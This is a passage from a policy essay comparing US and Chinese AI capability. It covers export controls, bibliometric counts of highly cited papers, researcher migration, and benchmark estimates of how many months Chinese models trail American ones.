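China may also have adapted in ways that need no new factories. Jin and colleagues tracked forks of projects related to large language models around major American policy events. A fork is a copy of a project's code that a developer makes in order to change it. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones, and the difference was greatest around controls that directly limited access to compute. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

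The study shows an association but does not establish that the controls caused the change. Chinese policy favoured open-source AI before the chip controls tightened, and companies have other reasons to publish their models, such as winning users abroad. Forks also do not measure capability. A rise in copying and adapting models is better evidence of wider AI use than of an ability to train a frontier model with fewer chips.

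The study's best-known example, DeepSeek, also partly supports Anthropic's argument. DeepSeek's engineers were very efficient, but they still relied on American hardware. They built the V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Anthropic adds that finding more efficient methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments.

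The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Denying China chips reduces its compute immediately, while the extra investment in Chinese factories takes years to yield more chips. The self-sufficiency objection is therefore weak if the decisive period comes in 2027 or 2028, but stronger if it comes in the 2030s, because Huawei would by then have had years of guaranteed demand.

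## What Georgetown's comparisons of AI research show

If Chinese developers get more chips, whether through looser rules or from Chinese factories, the forecast of a lasting American lead depends more on research. Outsiders can't see what companies learn from private experiments, but they can count published papers and the citations those papers receive. A standard source for this comparison is *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, a brief from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that compared the two countries under twelve headings in 2020. The brief's data cover 2010 to 2019.

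The brief addresses a common complaint, which some Chinese researchers share, that China produces a great deal of AI research but few original ideas. CSET therefore counted only papers that were among the top 5% by citations or appeared at one of 13 leading AI conferences.

### How CSET counts papers

CSET built its large collection of papers by merging several databases and removing duplicates. In a later article on good practice in measuring research, CSET lists six sources, including Web of Science, a commercial index of scholarly publications; China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major database of Chinese-language work; and arXiv, where researchers post preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. Preprints matter because AI companies often use them to announce new methods. One OpenAI preprint, "Deep Double Descent", ranked in the top 1% of computer science papers from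 2019.

Comparing countries' AI research requires deciding which papers are about AI, and the field has no agreed boundary. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) relied on how researchers classify their own work. They trained a model to recognise AI research using papers on arXiv, where researchers choose subject tags from a fixed list and the site's editors correct them. CSET could then apply the same standard to untagged papers. According to CSET's later article, the 2010–2019 comparison instead used research clusters, which are groups of papers that often cite each other.

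CSET assigns papers to countries by the authors' institutions, so a paper by a Chinese citizen working at Stanford counts as American. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each.

CSET ranks each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same year and field, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and researchers cite more in some fields than in others. If a field produced 10,000 papers in 2019, its top 5% are the 500 most cited. Those 500 all count equally, even if the most cited has a hundred times as many citations as the least cited.

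The conference test relies on the judgement of reviewers. AI researchers present much of their best work at annual conferences such as NeurIPS, where reviewers turn down most submissions. Reviewers decide before anyone has had much chance to cite a paper, so the test gives results sooner but also counts some papers that turn out not to matter.

### The results for 2010 to 2019

In 2010, Chinese researchers published half as many top-5% papers as American researchers. By 2019 they published the same number. The two countries together produced about 65% of the world's highly cited AI research.

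Between 2010 and 2019, China's share of conference papers rose from 13% to 31%, while the American share slipped from 55% to 51%. American researchers therefore still had about 1.6 times as many conference papers as Chinese researchers in 2019, the year they lost their lead in highly cited papers. The gap had narrowed from 42 percentage points to 20, and at that pace it would have closed around 2027.

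Part of the difference probably comes from what each test covers. Leading conferences publish in English and favour new methods, while the top 5% by citations also includes journal articles and applied work.

CSET also looked at which research clusters contained each country's best papers. The Chinese ones were concentrated in general computer vision, which deals with recognising what is in images, and in uses of AI for surveillance and industry. The American ones were concentrated in AI ethics and safety and in new deep-learning methods, including deep reinforcement learning and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These concentrations show what each country specialises in, not which country leads, because a cluster can hold an unusually large part of China's best work even if Americans wrote more of the papers in it.

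Still, the American specialities were more relevant to frontier models, which developers build by training transformers and then refining them with reinforcement learning. The 2019 tie in the brief therefore somewhat understates the United States' chances of having the best language models.

### Why later counts disagree

CSET has since repeated the comparison with a looser cut-off, the top 10%. Its data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory, publishes separate figures for English-language papers in its online Research Almanac. In 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative used similar data for a forecasting question about the top 1%. The results range from a clear American lead to a clear Chinese one.

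| What counts as high-impact | Years | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at 13 leading conferences | 2019 | United States, 51% to 31% |
| Top 1% by citations | about 2021 | United States, by a shrinking margin |
| Top 5% by citations | 2019 | Neither |
| Top 10%, with Chinese-language sources | 2018–2022 | China |
| Top 10%, English-language papers only | 2017–2022 | United States, 36% to 31% |
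| Top 10%, English-language papers only, newer release | 2019–2024 | China, 33% to 24% |

#### The cut-off

The United States does better against China when the comparison is limited to the most heavily cited papers. CSET found that China passed the United States in the top 10% of papers by citations in 2016, three years before it drew level in the top 5%. China was still behind in the top 1% in 2021, though an Allen Institute forecast predicted that it would overtake the United States there in 2025.

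The cut-off may not explain the whole three-year difference, because CSET used its AI classifier for the top-10% count and research clusters for the earlier count. But CSET had already found in the earlier analysis that changing the cut-off changed the result.

A strict cut-off, such as the top 1% of papers, seems to suit the two-country model better. The Observatory's latest data include about 1.8 million AI papers, so the top 10% is about 180,000, and frontier developers can depend on only a small fraction of those. But a top-1% comparison uses fewer papers and varies more from year to year.

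#### Chinese-language papers

Two Georgetown results in the table cover the top 10% over almost the same years, but one has China ahead and the other has the United States ahead. Language is probably one reason for the difference. CSET added CNKI to its collection to get a broader view of research than English-language databases give. But the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that Chinese policies have since made such data hard to get. The Almanac therefore leaves out papers without an English title or abstract.

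Leaving out Chinese-language papers would lower China's measured output, and it can also affect the count of highly cited papers. If CSET added 100,000 Chinese-language papers that hardly anyone cites, the top 10% would have room for 10,000 more papers. Most of these places would go to English-language papers that had just missed the cutoff, which would help whichever country had more of them. The added papers would also cite other work, much of it presumably Chinese, and so move some Chinese papers up the ranking.

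The two counts also rank papers against different groups. The Almanac takes the most cited tenth of AI papers. CSET ranks AI papers within broader subject fields. If AI papers get more citations than other papers in those fields, more than a tenth of them will make the top 10%, which would again work like a looser cut-off.

#### The definition of the field

AI research covers so many fields that a country can lead overall while trailing in important ones. CSET found that Chinese researchers published a larger number of highly cited AI papers than Americans in 2018–2022, but Americans published more of them in machine learning and in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.

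The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) examined the same two subfields and put China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about level in language. Unlike CSET, it used only Web of Science, found papers by keyword, divided the credit for joint papers among their authors, and ranked papers within each technology rather than within a broader subject. Comparing the two studies can't show which of these four differences changed the result.

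### Citations from the same country

Highly cited Chinese papers in CSET's brief got 35% of their citations from outside China and 65% from inside it. If researchers ignored nationality when citing, the domestic share would match China's share of the papers doing the citing. China produced about 25% of English-language AI papers in 2017–2022. Including Chinese-language papers raises that share, but probably not enough to explain the 65%.

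Chinese researchers may cite each other because they know the work of colleagues who speak their language and study the same problems, rather than out of loyalty. American researchers presumably do this too, but American papers also had more citations from abroad, which CSET attributes to closer ties with other countries that produce a lot of AI research.

Domestic citation raises a country's citation counts as it publishes more papers, even if their quality stays the same. For example, 65 of a Chinese paper's 100 citations might come from China. If the number of Chinese papers doubled and nothing else changed, a paper of the same quality would collect about 165. Between 2019 and 2024, China's output of English-language AI papers rose 119% and America's rose 35%, so this effect has favoured China.

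Domestic citations can't account for all of China's rise, because foreign citations of Chinese papers also increased steadily. It also isn't clear that foreign citations are the better measure for forecasting AI models, since a method that foreigners ignore still helps the Chinese laboratories that use it. Foreign citations are better evidence of influence on the world's research, but domestic ones may better indicate whether a country has a research community that can build on its own work.

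### Papers with authors in both countries

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together over about a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used the Observatory's data. How analysts assign credit for such papers can reverse the result of a comparison between the two countries.

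Suppose 12 papers count as highly cited. American teams wrote five and Chinese teams wrote four. The other three are joint papers, each with one author in the United States and four in China.

| Way of counting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Each country gets full credit for joint papers | 8 | 7 |
| Joint papers left out | 5 | 4 |
| Authors share the credit equally | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Giving each country full credit for the three joint papers raises the total from 12 to 15, because those papers are counted twice. Dividing the credit among co-authors keeps the total at 12 but puts China ahead. CSET gives full credit because nobody can see how much each co-author contributed.

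In the real data, double counting makes the two countries look more alike than they are. In 2019, joint papers made up 24% of each country's top-5% papers, which fits with the two countries having equal totals. In 2021, CSET found, they made up 28% of American papers in the top 10% and about 17% of Chinese ones. These are the same papers in both cases, so if U is the American total and C the Chinese total,

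0.28 × U = 0.17 × C

China had about 1.65 times as many highly cited papers as the United States, and about 1.9 times as many when papers written jointly by the two countries are excluded. China's lead in the top 10% therefore does not depend on collaboration with Americans. CSET confirms that much of China's gain on the United States came from papers without foreign co-authors.

That is compatible with another of CSET's findings. Across all fields of science in 2010–2022, 33% of China's international papers were in the top 10%, but only 10% of its purely domestic ones were. China publishes so many domestic papers that a tenth of them is still a large number. The difference between the two rates doesn't prove that working with foreigners improves research, because strong researchers are more likely to find foreign partners and an international paper has authors in at least two countries to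 make it known.

By 2021, the United States relied on joint AI research more than China did, at least among the top 10% of papers by citations. More than a quarter of the American papers in that group had Chinese co-authors, while a sixth of the Chinese papers had American co-authors. The Emerging Technology Observatory recorded a 3% rise in joint AI papers from 2020 to 2021, against the trend in other fields. But when both countries publish more every year, the number of joint papers can rise even as their share of research falls. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* adjusts for this growth and finds a steeper decline in collaboration across critical technologies.

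### Newer data by field

CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024) notes that Axios, using data from the Emerging Technology Observatory, reported in May 2024 that China was the top producer of research in more than half of AI's prominent fields. This ranking counts papers and doesn't measure their influence. Using the same data, the Observatory's *The state of global AI research* found that 36% of highly cited AI papers had American authors and 31% had Chinese authors.

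The fields also differ greatly in how much they matter to frontier AI. Around that time, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Red-hot topics in AI research* searched nearly 86,000 research clusters for those that were both very large and growing fast. Only 39 qualified, and 21 of these were about AI. One of the 21 covered large language models, while others covered diagnosing plant diseases, monitoring lithium-ion batteries and teaching schoolchildren about AI. If Axios's count used clusters like these, a lead in diagnosing plant diseases counted as much as a lead in large language models.

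The Observatory's newest release, covering 2019 to 2024, allows a better comparison. This table shows each country's share of the top 10% of English-language papers in several fields and how many citations those papers received on average.

| Field | China's share | US share | Citations per Chinese paper | Citations per US paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 33% | 24% | 115 | 153 |
| Computer vision | 44% | 20% | 135 | 198 |
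| Robotics | 34% | 25% | 69 | 90 |
| Autonomous systems | 26% | 26% | 120 | 143 |
| Large language models | 24% | 22% | 273 | 426 |
| Natural language processing | 20% | 26% | 146 | 193 |
| AI safety | 16% | 30% | 172 | 235 |

China's lead is still largest in computer vision, and the United States' lead is still largest in safety, although Chinese output in safety more than quadrupled over the period. About 30% of AI papers are about vision, so China's large lead there strongly affects the total for all AI.

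American papers have more citations on average in every field, even among papers that are already highly cited. So although China has 38% more papers than the US in the top 10% of all AI research, those papers have only 4% more citations in total. In research on large language models, American papers have about 40% more citations in total, even though there are fewer of them.

A few famous papers can pull up average citation counts. One American language-model paper with 100,000 citations would raise the American average by 35, so only four or five like it would account for the whole difference from China. The average is therefore a poor guide to the typical paper, but it may be a better guide to who produces the most widely used ideas.

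China's two-point lead in language models is too small to rely on. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 66% in that field, compared with 95% for all AI. The remaining countries have 1% or less each, so the Observatory probably doesn't know which countries many highly cited language-model papers came from. If slightly more of those papers came from the United States than from China, the order would change.

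#### Did the lead change hands?

The American share of highly cited papers was 36% in the Observatory's older release, which covers 2017–2022, and 24% in the newer one, which covers 2019–2024. The two periods have four years in common, so the difference does not by itself show that the United States lost its lead between the releases. Given how fast the field grew, the last two years could plausibly have contributed 40% of the papers in the newer period. In that case, if the American share was 33% in the four common years, it would have had to fall to about 10% in 2023 and 2024 to bring the average down to 24%.

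A collapse that sudden is hard to believe, and at least part of it probably reflects better data. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where authors work, and the Observatory's *Documentation* for the underlying collection shows that its sources have changed since CSET's earlier studies. The newer release is the better guide to who is ahead now, but comparing the two releases doesn't show how fast the position changed.

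### What a lead in papers is worth

The third premise of the two-country model also covers methods that companies keep private, but these studies can test it only for published research. Even for published research, CSET warns that output is not the same as leadership in technology, and the Emerging Technology Observatory advises against using its Almanac to decide which country is ahead.

Each country can read the other's papers, so a lead in publications is useful mainly as evidence that a country has many people who can develop new methods and apply them.

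The people who matter most for frontier models work at companies, but the papers in these counts come largely from universities and state institutes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has more highly cited AI papers than any other organisation in the world. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures for all AI papers, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia averaged more than 100 citations per paper in 2019–2024, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu averaged between 62 and 71. But two other American companies, IBM and Amazon, averaged fewer than 50.

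The evidence supports a narrower claim than the premise makes. The United States led at the top conferences and in citations from abroad up to 2019, and its most cited papers still attract more attention than China's, but it does not have a general lead in the number of highly cited papers. China also gained on the United States throughout the 2010s, both at the conferences and in the top 5%. Anyone forecasting to 2028 or beyond would therefore need a reason to expect the American leads to last, even on the measures most favourable to the United States.

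## AI research since 2020: publications, talent and unpublished work

CSET's detailed comparison ends in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. The claim that the United States leads in AI research has since become harder to assess, because it can refer to published papers, methods that companies keep secret, or the people who do the work.

### Published papers

Chinese researchers now write about three times as many AI papers as American researchers do. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, found that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 20.6% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 18.5% to 12.0%. Hung used OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, and divided the credit for joint papers among their authors. The 2025 figures are provisional because databases take time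 to add new papers.

Stanford HAI gives lower figures for 2024, 17.8% for China and 7.3% for the United States, but it could not assign a country to 39% of the papers. Excluding those papers, the shares would be about 29% and 12%, fairly close to Hung's for that year.

The number of papers is a poor guide to who leads. China published nearly twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2010, by Hung's count, but CSET found that it had only half as many as the United States in the top 5% by citations that year.

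Hung also estimates that China accounted for about 48% of "high-impact" papers in 2025 and the United States for 13–14%, but never defines "high-impact", so the result is hard to compare with CSET's. The same analysis gives Chinese papers an average of about 38 citations in 2025 and American papers about 15. Both numbers look too high for papers at most a year or so old. They also conflict with the Emerging Technology Observatory's finding that highly cited American papers attract more citations on average than highly cited Chinese ones.

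A better-defined measure is Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most cited AI papers from each year:

| Year of publication | Papers with US authors | Papers with Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

The American lead shrank from 31 papers to five in three years. The 2024 list may still change as citations accumulate. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If at least six of those had no mainland authors, China and Hong Kong together would have had more papers on the list than the United States.

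Conferences show the same trend. CSET's data on 13 leading conferences suggested that China would catch up around 2027. According to The Economist, 2025 was the first year in which more papers at NeurIPS, the largest of them, had lead authors in China than in either the United States or Europe. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes an analysis of ICLR, another leading conference, in which mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from the top 50 institutions in April 2026. That analysis spread on social media, and counting only the top 50 favours a country whose research is concentrated in a few big universities.

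The United States no longer leads in published AI research. It still led in the most cited papers of 2024, but only by five papers, which is too small a margin to support a forecast.

### What companies don't publish

Counting papers may no longer be the right way to measure AI research. In 2025, companies made 87 of the 95 models that Epoch AI listed as notable, and universities made one. But companies contributed six of the 100 most cited papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022.

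The United States produced more notable models than China in 2025, 50 to 30. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a web summary of the same chapter, gives 59 and 35, nearly the same ratio. Epoch AI selects these models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, were historically important or were highly cited. The count doesn't measure their quality, and a country can produce more of them because it has more chips and money rather than better ideas.

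The main objection to counting papers is that the leading American companies do not publish their most valuable methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest models. Chinese developers more often publish both technical reports and weights, but they are not completely open. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, so these must include at least half of the 30 Chinese ones.

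Secrecy could hide an American lead. Suppose American researchers discover 60 valuable methods and publish a quarter of them, while Chinese researchers discover 40 and publish three quarters. Readers would see 15 American methods and 30 Chinese ones, so China would appear to be ahead by two to one, although Americans had discovered one and a half times as many. But readers would see the same numbers if Americans had discovered only 20 methods and published three quarters of them.

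Studies of individual scientists have the same problem. Hung cites research showing that highly cited scientists who join large technology companies then publish less novel and less cited work. They may have become less inventive or stopped publishing their best ideas.

A better model is not enough to show that a company has better secret methods, because the company may also have used more compute. Separating the two causes requires knowing how much compute each company used. Stanford HAI warns that nobody can fully substantiate comparisons of American and Chinese training compute, because American companies don't report theirs.

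There is still some reason to expect an American lead in secret methods. American developers have far more chips for experiments, and they would gain little from secrecy if their rivals already knew everything they were hiding. Outsiders can't test how large the lead is or whether it is growing. The lead also belongs to particular companies, since a method that only OpenAI knows doesn't help Google. Secrecy therefore slows the spread of ideas within the United States as well as to China.

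### How each country uses the other's methods

Researchers in both countries have built on methods published in the other. Chinese language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Chinese researchers also adapted BERT, a Google language model, to Chinese. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China’s AI Researchers*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, cites the BERT work to argue that Chinese universities were mostly spreading American ideas as late as 2021.

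The most important idea to travel the other way was ResNet, which Kaiming He and colleagues developed at Microsoft's research centre in Beijing. It made it practical to train very deep neural networks. Each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input, so information can pass through the network without every layer having to reproduce it. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post article, cites Nature's finding that the ResNet paper is the most cited research of this century. ChatGPT and Gemini both use the idea. Whether the paper counts as Chinese or American depends on whether papers are classified by laboratory location or company headquarters.

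A more recent, wholly Chinese example is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek described in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Older methods needed a second network to predict how good an answer would be, which took extra memory and compute. The American developers Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI have since used GRPO to train their own models.

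Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) point out in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that American start-ups also build directly on Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen. The start-ups often choose these models for their combination of performance and cost.

A Chinese lead in publications is less useful to China because American companies can read a Chinese paper the day it appears, test the method on more chips and keep any improvements secret. Chinese developers can't do the same with unpublished American work, though they can hire people who know it or learn from the finished models through distillation. If American companies publish less and Chinese ones stay open, China could lead in papers for years without getting ahead in models. American companies would benefit less if Chinese developers became more secretive too.

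### Where the top researchers work

Most studies of elite AI talent look at researchers who publish at NeurIPS, because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions. The largest is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of these authors, using histories that researchers had entered on the conference's submission site.

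The Economist instead took a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It followed the method of an earlier series by the Paulson Institute, whose 2019 sample had 675 authors.

| Study | Conference year | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulson Institute | 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| Paulson Institute | 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| The Economist | 2025 | 32% | 37% |
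| Carnegie Endowment | 2022 | 46% | 27% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2025 | 34% | 41% |

Ma and Yang could trace only 40% of the authors, and people who fill in a complete career history may not be typical. But China also leads in the Economist's random sample, so the change is probably real.

NeurIPS authors may not represent AI researchers as a whole. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while the best American researchers increasingly work at secretive companies. A scientist who leaves Stanford for Anthropic and stops publishing drops out of these samples, even though she still works on AI in the United States.

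Wider headcounts favour China even more. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. About 47% of those in China are students, against roughly 30% in the West, so excluding students would reduce the ratio from 3.6:1 to about 2.8:1. Stanford HAI uses a dataset that leaves out China when it claims that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, with 220,520 authors and inventors.

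#### Chinese researchers in American laboratories

Researchers educated in China do much of America's AI research. Studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from. At American institutions, 27% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 had a first degree from China. The share was 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. It was roughly 35% in the Economist's 2025 sample, about the same as the share with American first degrees.

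There is less evidence about the companies that build frontier models. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The contributors included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher.

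#### Who stays and who returns

Most Chinese researchers who were established in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were studying or working at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American ones, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is close to the earlier rate reported in CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*, which found that nine in ten Chinese students who finished AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years.

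A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi.

The bigger change is among people who never leave China. The share of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree who were working in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned also rose, from 12% to 28%. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87% stayed, because they followed people who were already in the United States in 2019, while the 2025 figure includes new graduates and people who studied in other countries.

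DeepSeek shows how much China can do with researchers it trained itself. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could find, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The Hoover Institution also reports that 70.3% of the researchers who had worked internationally ended up in China, and treats this as an American failure to keep talent. But people who work for a Chinese company are very likely to live in China, so this figure doesn't measure how often Chinese researchers in general return.

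### Immigration policy

American policy has made the United States less attractive to the next generation of researchers. Since 2018, Chinese students have faced visa restrictions and long delays, and some researchers have faced espionage accusations that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Last year Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. The Trump administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

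Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. US policy is probably not the only cause, because China's universities and AI companies have improved, and its Qiming Plan offers returning scientists salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing.

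China has had much less success recruiting foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. China can draw on a very large population, but the United States can still recruit from the whole world if it chooses to.

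People who move between countries also spread knowledge that papers leave out. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a Singapore-based scholar predicts that students and mid-career engineers will find it harder to move, and warns that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning the skills that people learn by working together and rarely write down. Tighter borders could help American companies keep their secrets, but would also deprive them of people who might have made new discoveries.

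The United States no longer has more AI researchers than China, even among authors at the most selective conference. Nobody has published comparable counts of frontier laboratory staff in both countries, so that comparison cannot be made. The Economist projects that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. The AI Futures Project estimates that, with equal compute, twice the talent would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and China has much less compute. If the decisive period comes in 2027 or 2028, American companies will mostly rely on people they already employ, who have tended to stay. By the 2030s, they will depend much more on recruiting the kind of students who are now choosing to remain in China.

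## How far Chinese models trail, and why the gap is small

American companies have better models than Chinese ones, as the fifth premise predicts, but their lead in models is much smaller than their lead in chips. In most measurements during 2026, the best Chinese models were two to eight months behind the best American models sold to the public.

### General ability

Many of the shortest estimates use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each new open-weight model, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the first closed model that scored as well on the index and counts the months between the two releases. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By mid-2026 it had fallen to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. These lags are a useful guide to the gap between the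 two countries, because the open models closest to the frontier are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The same 8 points therefore correspond to eight months between those two models but four months between open and closed models, most likely because progress has sped up. A lag can shrink in months while the gap in ability stays the same.

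The longest recent estimate comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

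p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then drew separate trend lines through the best American and best Chinese models and measured the time between them. On its scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

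CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, and it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### Cybersecurity

Governments watch hacking ability closely because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about level with closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months.

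A model that is half a year behind can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each.

| Measurement | Chinese or open-weight model | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 |
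| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI's index | best open-weight models | average since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 |
| AISI, cyber only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber only | open-weight models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

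DeepSeek V4 Pro is 2.2 months behind American models on one measure and eight on another. Part of the difference comes from how analysts turn scores into months. scaling01 describes three ways to do it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models released in January and May score 100 and 140, and a Chinese model released in July scores 120. The Chinese model is two months behind when compared with the American model scoring above it and six months behind when compared with the one below. A straight line between the two American models gives four months. scaling01 prefers fitted trend lines, which treat both sides alike, but admits that they can hide a sudden change such as an unusually good new model.

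The choice of tests also matters. This table shows some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek's model and two American ones, the leading GPT-5.5 and the small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% | 73% |
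| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% | 32% |

On mathematics tests, every model scores so close to perfect that a better one can't score much higher. An index that includes many such tests will make the gap look small.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests so that its scores overstate its everyday performance. DeepSeek's own results, on tests it chose, put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and it keeps PortBench private so that nobody can train on it. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

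But CAISI's results are weak evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model for public benchmarks more than American companies do. GPT-5.4 mini scores almost the same as DeepSeek's model on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and its score drops just as much on PortBench. PortBench is probably just harder, so it separates the best models from the rest. If so, the longer lags are a better guide to difficult work, because the shorter ones come from tasks that many models can already do.

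### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers had until then relied on estimates that Chinese models trailed by six to 12 months. Fortune (2026) adds that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for another six months.

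K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), but Artificial Analysis placed it third overall, behind both. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

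That was too strong as a general claim. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest American models in cybersecurity. Fedasiuk was also writing just after the release, when a lag is at its shortest. If a developer releases a model that is three months behind and nothing better for six months, it will be nine months behind just before its next release. Several Chinese developers take turns having the country's best model, so the national lag varies less, but it still depends on when it is measured.

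### What the measurements leave out

All these estimates are for models that outsiders can test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If American companies wait three months and Chinese ones a week, a three-month lag between public models means a lag of nearly six months between the models in their labs.

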